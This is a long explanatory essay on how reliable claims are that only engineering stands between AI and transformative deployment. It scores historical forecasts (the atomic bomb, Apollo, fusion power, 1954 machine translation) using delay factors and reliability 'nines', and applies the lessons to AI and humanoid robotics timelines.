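# How reliable are claims that only engineering separates AI from transformative deployment?

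## What the claim says and how it can be scored

Developers of a new technology often say that the science behind it is done and that only engineering remains. For example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), that fifteen years of progress in deep learning, the method behind today's AI, had "not required much new theory". He predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. An only-engineering claim is that reaching a goal takes no new scientific idea, only known kinds of development work. People have made such claims about nuclear weapons, machine translation and driverless cars, sometimes correctly. For AI, the goal is usually transformative deployment, which means that AI is used so widely, and works so independently, that it changes how a large part of the economy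 works.

### Three readings

"Only engineering remains" can mean that reaching the goal requires no new ideas, that the remaining work is predictable enough for a competent team to list the tasks and estimate the cost of each, or that the work will end soon. Listeners easily infer the third meaning, even though the phrase gives no date.

Suppose a city decides to replace all its lead water pipes. Plumbers have known how to do this for generations. But the city's records are poor, crews have to dig up a street to learn what lies under it, and the city could have anywhere from 40,000 to 90,000 lead pipes. At 1,500 replacements a year, the job will take between 27 and 60 years. It needs no new idea, but the city can't predict when it will finish, and it won't finish soon. Better records would improve the forecast without speeding up the work. If the city knew it had exactly 60,000 lead pipes,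 it could plan the job to the month, but the job would still take 40 years.

A goal may also need a new idea and still be close, so showing that AI lacks some idea doesn't show that the goal is far away. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this point using the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Five years passed between the transformer's invention and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building bigger systems, and those big systems now exist. A new design invented in 2030 could reach full size quickly.

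Even people who agree about much else disagree on dates. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the forecaster Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

### From existence proof to wide adoption

A technology typically passes through four stages. The first is an existence proof, which is evidence that a thing can be done at all, such as a natural example or one laboratory success. The second is a demonstration, in which a system works under chosen conditions with its makers present. The third is unattended service, in which the public or firms use the system routinely and no person checks each action. The fourth is wide adoption, and a technology becomes transformative only at this stage. These stages are a coarse version of the "long causal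 chain" from AI capability to its effects on society that the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that benefits and harms arrive when people deploy a system, not when they develop it.

When an existence proof hasn't led to a demonstration, the reason is usually that people don't know how the example works or can't copy it, so what's missing may well be an idea. Birds proved that heavy bodies can fly, but flapping turned out to be a poor design for aircraft. The human hand likewise proves that fine manipulation is possible, but Deepu Talla, a vice-president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said in November 2026 that extremely precise work with five robot fingers still needs considerable further research and innovation, as Kwon (2026) reported in *엔비디아 부사장 "자율주행·이동로봇, 초기 상용화 진입…휴머노이드는 아직"*.

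Makers control the conditions of a demonstration, but in unattended service strangers use the system in rooms nobody prepared, with no engineer there to restart it. Robot builders give separate dates for the two stages. In BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese ‘robot brain’ startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026), the head of a leading Chinese developer expects humanoids to do most general-purpose tasks from spoken instructions as early as 2027, but expects usefulness around the house to take much longer. In International Business Times' *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade* (2026), Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, puts truly versatile humanoids five to ten years off if development goes slowly. In TechRadar's *Robots could get a ‘ChatGPT moment’*, he expects a breakthrough in one to two years. These forecasts are compatible because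 a breakthrough is not yet a versatile product, but a reader who saw only one of the headlines would expect either 2027 or 2036.

The step from service to wide adoption can fail even when the machine works. Talla named five conditions for putting robots to work in the millions: accuracy across varied tasks, reliability over many repetitions, safety, cost, and people's willingness to have robots around them. Better technology alone will not settle the last two. Integration, the work of fitting a system into existing tools, procedures, laws and jobs, also happens mostly at this step, and customers and regulators control much of it. For this reason, Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

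Adoption is also harder to forecast than the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2021 scenario by Kokotajlo that described the AI of the following years with striking accuracy but, as Kokotajlo later conceded, mostly got even the direction of its social effects wrong. This is only one forecaster, but it suggests that "the remaining work is predictable" becomes less plausible the further along the chain the goal lies. This doesn't mean adoption is always slow. Talla said that factories and warehouses took in about ten times as many mobile robots in the past year as in the year before, but gave no starting number.

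### Nines of reliability

Much of the gap between a demonstration and unattended service is a matter of failure rates, which engineers count in nines. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, at 99% it has two, and at 99.99% it has four. Each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, so a failure rate *f* corresponds to −log₁₀ *f* nines. A system that acts 1,000 times a day, or 365,000 times a year, would fail on average 36,500 times a year with one nine, 3,650 times with two, and about 37 times with four.

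| Success rate | Nines | Failures per day | Failures per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1 | 100 | 36,500 |
| 99% | 2 | 10 | 3,650 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1 | 365 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 0.1 | about 37 |

At a 99% success rate on 1,000 tasks a day, somebody has to clean up after ten failures a day, so the owner still has to pay a person to stay nearby. At 99.99%, a failure happens about every ten days. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a failure does. About 37 failures a year would be acceptable in a laundry that folds shirts, but not in a hospital that gives out doses of medicine.

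The Chinese startup Spirit AI reports 90% success, or one nine, on simple tasks in structured living rooms, according to International Business Times' *Humanoid Robots Are Closing In on Their ‘ChatGPT Moment,’ Chinese Startup Says* (2026). Reaching four nines (99.99%) would mean cutting failures by a factor of 1,000, and the current success rate is probably lower in ordinary living rooms.

A flawless demonstration is weak evidence that a system is 99.99% reliable per action rather than 99%. A system with 99% reliability completes a demonstration of 50 actions without a fault about 60% of the time, compared with more than 99% of the time for a system with 99.99% reliability. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, a tester needs about 300 actions in a row without a failure. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000.

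Long tasks make the problem worse. If a task takes 100 steps, each step works 99% of the time, and any slip ruins the result, the task succeeds only 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.99% per step, it succeeds 99% of the time. These figures assume that failures are independent and that nobody repairs them, so a system that detects and corrects its own mistakes will do better.

How much work it takes to add a nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9% reliability, depends on where the failures come from. A system with 99% reliability might have ten causes of failure, each of which strikes once in 1,000 actions. At 1,000 actions a day, each cause turns up about once a day, and engineers add a nine by fixing nine of them. Another system with the same reliability might have 1,000 causes, each of which strikes once in 100,000 actions. Each then turns up about once in 100 days, and adding a nine takes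 900 fixes. Engineers call such a collection of rare situations, which together cause a large share of failures, the long tail. The fixes in both systems could all be made without a new idea, but the second system needs far more of them, and builders may not know which kind of system they have.

### Scoring a past claim

To compare claims made decades apart, it helps to ask the same five questions of each.

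1. What already worked when someone made the claim?
2. What did that person promise, and by when?
3. What arrived, and when?
4. Did anyone narrow the goal along the way?
5. Did a new idea prove necessary?

A claim's starting stage depends on what had already worked when the claim was made. A promise based on a natural example is a different kind of bet from one based on a machine already in service, even if the wording is the same.

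The promise can be scored only if it is specific enough to fail. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that when OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in September 2026, neither gave a definition, test or threshold. Without one, their statements can't be scored, even if they were sincere. Brockman had conceded that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" in a briefing quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

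Narrowing happens when a promoter delivers something easier than the original goal and declares success. Skeptics do something similar, which Aaronson (2026) calls a "neverending shell game" in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. When AI achieves a dramatic feat, the skeptic replies that no one ever denied it could, then names another. The remedy in both cases is to hold people to the wording they used at the time.

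The dates give the delay factor, which is the time a goal took divided by the time promised. Suppose a firm announces in 2010 that its machine will sort mixed hospital laundry unattended by 2014. The machine can already sort towels in a laboratory while two engineers watch. In 2016 the firm sells a version that handles only flat sheets. In 2020, after a university group invents a sensor for objects left in pockets, the machine sorts mixed laundry unattended. The firm promised four years and took ten, so the delay factor is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. Counting the sheet sorter as the promised machine would give 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, so any narrowing of the goal needs its own entry. If the full machine had still not arrived in 2026, the factor would be at least 16 ÷ 4 = 4.

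A factor of 1 means on schedule, and a factor below 1 means early, as happened with some forecasts about language models. The factor should be reported with the slip in years, because a two-year slip gives a factor of 3 on a one-year promise but only 1.1 on a twenty-year promise. A promise of "five to ten years" gives two factors, one for each end of the range. An average over many cases is only as good as the choice of cases, since people remember famous failures better than projects that finished with little notice.

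### Where science ends and engineering begins

Whether a new idea proved necessary is the hardest of the five questions, because no agreed line separates science from engineering. The transformer, for example, seems clearly to be a new idea but could also be classed as engineering. Before its publication in 2017, many researchers had already seen the value of attention, its central mechanism, which lets a network pass information across long stretches of text. Patel reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. On that account, it was a clever assembly of known parts, like a lot of engineering.

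Less glamorous work raises the same difficulty. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study of why the first phase of training language models, on large bodies of text, improved between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the gain than better network designs, and the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and generate it artificially. A new filtering method is an idea of a sort, but few people would call it a scientific discovery.

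Reliability can be classed as either an engineering problem or a research problem. The arithmetic above is based on the first view, in which reliability improves as engineers find and fix faults. The Effective Altruism Forum post *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* puts it among the problems of fundamental research, next to continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training). Both views may be right about different systems, because some failures have causes that engineers can remove one at a time and others come from the basic design.

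The balance also shifts within a single field. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, recalls that AI was mostly research before deep learning took off, whereas today the best researchers are known for implementing and scaling their ideas in complex systems. Lambert, who works on language models, expects AI coding tools to make engineering less of a bottleneck again, without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

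A promoter can use this vagueness to defend a claim after the fact. The laundry firm could call the pocket sensor "just engineering", along with any other invention the machine turned out to need, and then no possible event would count against the claim. A skeptic can also exploit the vagueness by calling every routine improvement a breakthrough.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and fourteen months later bet that researchers would find a new architecture as big an advance as the transformer had been. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus treats this as a retreat. It may be one, but Altman could expect a better architecture without believing that AGI requires it, since a new design could speed up a project that would have succeeded anyway.

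A workable test has to compare later ideas with what existed when the claim was made. An idea counts as new if nobody in the field had a working version of it by then, and as necessary if nobody reached the goal without it. By this standard the pocket sensor was new, and it was necessary unless some rival sorted mixed laundry without it. Deciding whether it was necessary still takes judgment, because nobody can rerun history to see whether a patient team would have managed without the sensor. The delay factor doesn't depend on that judgment, because the firm took ten years instead of four whether or not the sensor counts as a necessary new idea.

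## From 1942: the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and fusion power

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, and the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon, both began with most of the science known and finished close to the dates their leaders gave. A leading physicist promised fusion power for the 1970s, but it still doesn't exist. All three efforts had able people and government money.

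### The bomb

By early 1942 physicists knew that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and that this fission releases more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In March, Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, told President Roosevelt that a bomb could be ready in 1944. On 2 December, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile of graphite and uranium that at first produced half a watt.

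The pile proved that a slow chain reaction was possible, but a bomb needs a fast one, and the physics of that was not quite settled. When the bomb laboratory opened at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in April 1943, nobody had measured how many neutrons fast fission releases, according to FAS's *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the laboratory's own history. The time between fissions might also have been longer than physicists assumed. An unfavorable answer on either point could have ruled out an efficient explosion, though the physicists thought this extremely unlikely.

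The simplest design was a gun that fires one piece of fissile material into another. Los Alamos planned a uranium gun, Little Boy, and a gun called Thin Man for plutonium, an artificial element bred in reactors. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium left too long in a reactor picks up an extra neutron and becomes plutonium-240, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts. Plutonium-240 fissions spontaneously, and the neutrons it releases would start the reaction too early, melting the two pieces before they met. Measurements on reactor-made plutonium confirmed the contamination, and on 17 July 1944 the project gave up the plutonium gun.

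That left implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it evenly until it is dense enough to sustain the reaction. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer had been experimenting with the method since 1943. According to Atomic Archive, the mathematician John von Neumann had argued that it would need less material than a gun, and that the material could be less pure. But nobody had made the method work. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganised Los Alamos around the problem that same July. Robert Bacher took over a division to design the bomb, and George Kistiakowsky led another for the explosives, according to Atomic Archive.

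That summer General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave the Army's chief of staff new dates. According to the official history held by OSTI, the US Energy Department's document archive, the dates were the second quarter of 1945 for implosion bombs, if experiments went well, and 1 August 1945 for a uranium bomb. The laboratory froze the uranium design in February 1945 and scheduled the plutonium test for 4 July, according to *Final Bomb Design*. The test took place on 16 July. American aircraft dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

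The delay factor is about 1.2 measured against Bush's date of 1944, and close to 1 measured against the dates Groves gave after the plutonium gun failed. The plutonium bomb needed implosion, which counts as a new idea because nobody had a working version in 1942. The uranium bomb used a gun instead, and its designers were so confident in the gun that they saw no need for a full-scale test before using it, according to the National Park Service's *Developing the Atomic Weapons*.

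So the claim held partly because the project was pursuing two kinds of bomb at once. Groves also paid for three ways of enriching uranium and for the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. In September 1944, the first large Hanford reactor shut down within hours of starting because of xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. Engineers at DuPont, which built the reactor, had left room for about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and the extra fuel overcame the xenon. This margin was expensive, and the whole project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. It had set off three nuclear explosions by the end of the war.

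### Apollo

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. The United States then had fifteen minutes of experience with human spaceflight, from Alan Shepard's flight twenty days earlier. The Soviet Union had put Yuri Gagarin in orbit in April. Rockets could reach orbit, engineers were already test-firing the huge F-1 engine, and the mechanics of the journey had been understood since Newton.

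NASA, the US space agency, lacked almost everything else. It needed a far bigger rocket, a lander, a spacesuit for walking on the Moon, a computer small enough to fly, and a heat shield for re-entry at 11 kilometres a second. No two spacecraft had ever met in orbit, and nobody was sure that the lunar surface would bear a lander's weight.

The F-1 engine is an example of the work that remained. Pressure waves in its combustion chamber could tear the engine apart in a fraction of a second, and the engineers had no theory for how to stop them. They set off small bombs inside running engines to trigger the waves, then changed the plate that sprays in the fuel and tried again. After roughly 2,000 full-scale firings, they had an engine in which the waves died out on their own, though they never had a full theory of why it worked.

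NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966, and Apollo cost about $25 billion in total. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, which gives a delay factor of about 0.95.

Kennedy's goal was also narrow. It set no target for cost, the number of trips or what the crew should do on arrival. In 1962 NASA could therefore choose a plan that threw away nearly all the hardware on each flight and sent only a light, two-person lander down to the surface. A programme meant to build a lunar base might have needed a different design. The reliability target was modest too. Crews set out to land seven times, the last in December 1972, and succeeded six times. That is a success rate of 86%, below even one nine (90%). A fire during a ground test had also killed three astronauts in 1967. Test pilots and a country in a race accepted those odds, but airline passengers would not.

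### Rickover's two reactors

Hyman Rickover, the naval officer in charge of building reactors for American submarines, had a low opinion of people who treated the remaining engineering as a detail. In *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo*, Rickover (1953) contrasted the "academic" reactor, which exists only in a study, with the practical one, using two lists whose items correspond almost exactly.

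| Academic reactor | Practical reactor | Why the difference matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | Complicated | Pumps, valves and controls hardly appear in a sketch, but any of them can stop the plant. |
| Small | Large | Shielding and access for repairs take up room. |
| Light | Heavy | Weight can decide whether a ship can carry the reactor at all. |
| Cheap | Very expensive | A sponsor who compares the two will favour the price that nobody has tested. |
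| Very quick to build | Slow to build and behind schedule | An estimate leaves out the problems that nobody has met yet. |
| Needs little development, mostly off-the-shelf parts | Needs immense development on apparently trivial items, especially corrosion | A part that works elsewhere may fail in hot water and radiation. |
| Flexible in purpose | No counterpart | A design with no definite job can't fail at it. |
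| In the study phase | Under construction now | Mistakes on paper cost an eraser, and mistakes in steel stay visible. |

His example was the metal cladding that seals uranium fuel off from the cooling water. A typical paper design assumed a simple cladding, water at 600 °F, and at least 10,000 megawatt-days of heat from each ton of fuel, but no such fuel had passed 4,000. Eight years of work at Hanford and other laboratories had not produced a cladding that performed really well even at 200 °F, and bare uranium reacts violently with water at 600 °F.

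Yet the paper designers were right that it could be done. N. Touran, who republished Rickover's memo in 2022, notes that modern reactors get more than 60,000 megawatt-days from a ton, in hot pressurised water. That is six times the figure Rickover mocked, though it took decades to reach. The designers were wrong about how much work it would take, which is what a buyer most needs to know from a forecast.

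Rickover was also not pessimistic about dates. The usual practice was to test the principle, then build a small prototype, then a demonstration plant, and finally a full-size plant. Rickover skipped these steps and ordered a full-scale prototype, according to INL, the national laboratory in Idaho. His first submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. Instead of relying on paper estimates, he started building early so that problems with the trivial items would appear while there was still time to fix them. His memo was still circulating among fusion researchers seventy years later, when a fusion newsletter sent it out in July 2025 under the heading *A Word to the Wise* (2025).

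### Seventy years of fusion dates

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and must not touch a solid wall. Most designs hold it in place with magnetic fields.

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva and predicted that someone would find a method for releasing fusion energy in a controlled way "within the next two decades", as quoted by Gateway House, an Indian think tank. He admitted that the technical problems were formidable but knew of no scientific reason why controlled fusion should be impossible, since the hydrogen bomb already worked. When reporters at the next conference asked how long controlled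 fusion would take now, he answered "Twenty minus two", according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems.

Bhabha was extrapolating from the hydrogen bomb, which had shown that fusion was possible. But the bomb was a poor model for a reactor, because it uses an atomic bomb to heat and compress its fuel. In laboratory experiments, plasma leaked out of its magnetic fields far faster than researchers had hoped. The tokamak, a ring-shaped Soviet machine, improved their prospects, but its results didn't impress Western physicists until 1968.

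The delay factor depends on what counts as controlling fusion. In 1991, European researchers produced more than a megawatt of fusion power from deuterium and tritium, for a factor of 1.8. In 2022, a fuel target first released more energy than the machine delivered to it, for a factor of 3.4. If the promise was useful electricity, the factor is above 3.5 and still growing.

In 1976, twenty-one years after Bhabha spoke, the US federal energy research agency of the time, ERDA, made a much more careful forecast. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* set out five levels of effort, called Logics, each with its own date for a demonstration reactor.

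| Logic | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost (1978 dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Arbitrary steady level | Possibly never | Not given |
| II | Moderate growth | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | Late 1990s | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | Every reasonable request | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic II, the slower plan, would have cost more than Logic IV because the laboratories would have had to pay their staff for more years. The planners also divided the work into 21 elements and classed only four as physics. The other 17 were engineering and technology, including materials, tritium processing, power handling and plant availability.

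Later plans moved the date back. A federal advisory committee, FPAC (1990), proposed a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040 if funding rose at once. The reference date was 22 years away in 1976 and 35 years away in 1990.

ITER, the international tokamak in southern France, has followed the same pattern. Construction began in 2010 with a target of 2018 for first plasma. In 2016 its council moved the target to 2025, and in 2024 a new plan set the start of research operation for 2035, as World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports. If the project keeps to its latest date, it will have taken 25 years instead of eight, or about 3.1 times as long as planned. This ratio slightly overstates the delay, because the 2035 milestone is a working research programme rather than the brief test planned for 2018.

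### Energy gain and net electricity

Fusion researchers measure progress by the gain, Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy that heats the fuel. A power station needs a Q above 1 because it loses energy when heating the fuel and again when turning heat into electricity.

Suppose a plant delivers one unit of heating to the fuel. It gets back Q units from fusion plus the unit it put in, and its turbines turn a fraction *t* of that heat into electricity. If the heating system has efficiency *h*, delivering the unit took 1/*h* units of electricity. The plant breaks even when *t*(Q + 1) = 1/*h*, or

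Q = 1/(*t* × *h*) − 1.

Q is the ratio of fusion power to the heating power delivered to the plasma. If a plant's turbines are 40% efficient and its heating system is 50% efficient, Q must exceed 4 before the plant generates more electricity than the heating system uses. The magnets, pumps and refrigeration also need electricity, so the Q needed for a net surplus is higher.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California heats and compresses a small fuel pellet with lasers. On 5 December 2022 its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15, for a gain of about 1.5. This was the first ignition in a laboratory, meaning that the fusion reactions heated the fuel enough to spread the burn. But the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, so their efficiency was about 0.7%. At that efficiency the formula requires a gain of about 365. More efficient lasers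 would lower the required gain a lot, but a power station would also have to fire several times a second, and NIF makes only a few ignition attempts a month.

ITER aims to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a ratio (Q) of 10. According to World Nuclear News, it may also draw another 300 megawatts of electricity while running, and it will generate none. Turbines with 40% efficiency would produce about 220 megawatts, less than the machine uses. This isn't a design flaw, since ITER is an experiment, but readers who take "ten times the energy" to describe a power station are thinking of the next generation of machines.

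### Late 2026

On 25 and 26 November 2026, crews at ITER lowered the seventh of the nine modules that make up the ring, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side at the tightest points. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) puts the project about six months ahead of its 2024 schedule, at a cost of €22 billion. The project is also about 17 years behind its original schedule, so reporting only the six-month lead would mislead. The last two modules should be in place by mid-2027. Twelve robots will then have to weld the nine sectors into one vessel without pulling the steel ring out of shape (Hochwarth, *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang*, 2026).

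Some of ITER's recent delays came from the kinds of problems Rickover listed. In 2022 the project disclosed that cooling pipes on its thermal shields had cracked from corrosion, and that the edges of some vessel sectors were too far out of shape to weld as planned.

The best-funded private fusion company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems of Massachusetts, also claims that only engineering remains. "We have the science that works", its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said in World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). The company is assembling a tokamak called SPARC, which should produce 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power at a gain above 10. It plans to follow SPARC with a 400-megawatt power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s.

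CFS has a better case than Bhabha had. Shankland (2026), writing for the company in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, says that outside experts had one real worry about SPARC, the magnets, and that the company has now tested 13 of the main ones with consistent results. These magnets use high-temperature superconductors, which physicists discovered in 1986, ten years after the American plan. In 2021 the company expected to run SPARC in 2025. By August 2026 it expected to start "in coming months". This is a short delay for fusion, but SPARC is a demonstration, and the power plant depends on it.

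Helion Energy, a company in Washington State, has agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity by 2028. In June, investors valued it at $15.5 billion (Proctor, 2026, *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy*). *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that by September the company was hedging on when it would sell electricity.

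Neither company has yet shown that it can solve the problems that come after a high gain:

- Materials. Fast neutrons carry about 80% of the energy of deuterium-tritium fusion. They knock atoms out of place in the surrounding steel and leave helium inside it, which makes it brittle. Engineers have no source intense enough to test materials under the neutron dose of a working plant.
- Tritium. A plant with a gigawatt of fusion power burns about 56 kilograms a year, and the world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms. The plant has to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons strike it. Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so the design needs a material that multiplies neutrons to make up for those that escape. In July 2026 Commonwealth Fusion joined a British research programme on breeding tritium, as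 Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026) announced.
- Heat exhaust. The plasma's waste heat and helium land on a narrow strip of wall, which has to survive around ten megawatts per square metre, for months at a time in a power plant.
- Uptime. ITER's goal is a burn of at least 400 seconds. A power station has to run for most of the year, and robots have to do its repairs because the neutrons make the structure radioactive.

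Helion plans to burn deuterium with helium-3, which would ease the neutron and tritium problems but needs a much hotter plasma. Other fusion developers still face all four problems, which were already among the 21 elements of the 1976 plan. The planners could identify the work, but they didn't know how long it would take.

### Was it the money?

Defenders of the old forecasts answer that fusion was late because governments didn't pay for it. They have a good case. The 1976 dates were conditional on funding, and the planners warned that at the lowest level of effort a practical system might never exist. In 1990 dollars, the whole programme would have cost about $36 billion. By 1990, when Logic V would have delivered a demonstration reactor, the United States had spent about $11 billion. The government never met the conditions for the 1998 date, so missing that date shouldn't count as a broken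 promise.

The defence doesn't apply to Bhabha, who attached no budget to his forecast and whose twenty years ended before the American plan existed. It also assumes that full funding would have produced the results the planners hoped for. One machine in the plan, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, did get its funding. It was due to start in mid-1981 and started in December 1982, a modest delay factor of about 1.3. Its designers had hoped to reach Q = 1, but its best experiments, in 1994, reached about 0.27. Europe's larger JET machine reached about 0.67 in 1997. If the next, much bigger reactors had been built on Logic V's schedule, engineers would have had to commit to their designs before they had these results.

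Early spending can also go to the wrong machine. ERAB (1986), a report by the Energy Department's advisory board, warned that the ordinary tokamak might not make the best reactor, and that settling on it too soon could delay an attractive reactor.

Underfunding probably delayed fusion by a decade or more. It is unlikely to explain the whole delay, since ITER has had construction money since 2010 and has still slipped by 17 years. Underfunding doesn't excuse the forecasts either. ERDA's planners noted that need, intent and funding are "finally decided by others", so anyone who gives a date for fusion is also predicting what governments will do. Private investors are now providing a new test of whether more money speeds up fusion. Commonwealth Fusion has raised $4 billion, which it estimates is about 30% of all the capital raised by the fusion industry, putting the total at around $13 billion.

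### What the successes had in common

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one customer, which was also the sponsor and could settle arguments by order. At ITER, 35 nations share the work, and even the vessel's nine sectors come from two suppliers, five from Europe and four from South Korea. The two American projects could also spend money to save time, on spare fuel channels or thousands of engine tests. They needed only a few units, so they didn't have to make mass production cheap, and everyone could tell when they had finished. A fusion company has to satisfy utilities, regulators and insurers at a price that competes with gas and solar power. It also has to do this with a first-of-a-kind plant, and such plants tend to run late.

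These advantages don't guarantee success. The US military spent about fifteen years and $1 billion on a nuclear-powered aircraft that never flew, and Kennedy cancelled it two months before his Moon speech. NIF had one government customer, a single machine and a very clear test. When it opened in 2009, its leaders aimed for ignition by 2012, but it took ten more years, making the wait about four times as long as planned. Their computer models had predicted a much better implosion than the lasers produced. Nobody had checked those models under the relevant conditions, whereas Apollo's engineers could rely on Newton's laws all the way to the Moon.

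The same science of fission served two goals, and the bomb came much sooner than large-scale electricity generation. The first bomb test took place two years and seven months after Fermi's pile. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began supplying electricity in December 1957, fifteen years after the pile. Nuclear power then took until the 1990s to reach its peak share of the world's electricity, about 18%.

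## 1954–2016: machine translation, speech recognition and expert systems

The people who first promised machines that could translate or take dictation were in a position more like Bhabha's than the Apollo engineers'. Interpreters and secretaries showed that these tasks were possible, but nobody knew how people did them. Researchers built small systems, showed them to reporters and extrapolated from them.

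### Sixty sentences in New York

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. Léon Dostert of Georgetown University organised the experiment with IBM. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the dictionary had 250 entries, counting word stems and endings separately, and the program had six rules. Each Russian entry had at most two English equivalents. Code numbers attached to neighbouring words determined which equivalent the computer printed and whether it swapped the word order.

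For example, the Russian verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes". The computer printed "appears" after "Vladimir" and "constitutes" after "law" because the linguists had given the two nouns different codes. In a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, the word before the verb was "compounds", which wasn't the verb's subject. In what Hutchins calls "a bit of trickery", the linguists gave that word the "constitutes" code anyway, and the English came out right.

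Most of the sixty-odd sentences were about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." None contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause. Russian has no words for "the" and "a", so a program translating it into English has to work out where to put them, but the team chose sentences that hardly needed them. The linguists had written the dictionary and picked the sentences together, so the demonstration could not show how the program would handle sentences chosen by anyone else.

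Dostert forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation might well be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. He compared the experiment to the Wright brothers' first flight and cautioned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. But he also told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which is 80 times the experiment's vocabulary with only about 17 times as many rules.

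The demonstration led the Central Intelligence Agency to fund a full-scale project at Georgetown, with about $400,000 over the first three years and nearly $1.5 million later. The new team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

### The box in the pen

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology hired Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in 1951 to survey the prospects for machine translation, and he became the field's best-known critic. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he imagined a children's story in which little John looks for his toy box and finds it. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the enclosure without thinking, because they know a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen.

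Bar-Hillel compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". Both sentences contain the same words, but "pen" needs a different translation in each, so a program that only checks which words are nearby can't choose the right one.

His colleagues replied that programmers could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel called this "utterly chimerical" because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and even that would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

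Bar-Hillel also explained why the early results looked so good. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 renderings remain. The job looks nearly done because the program has eliminated more than 99% of the candidates, but the four remaining words are the hard ones. He called this the "80% fallacy". He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few percent to remain impossible.

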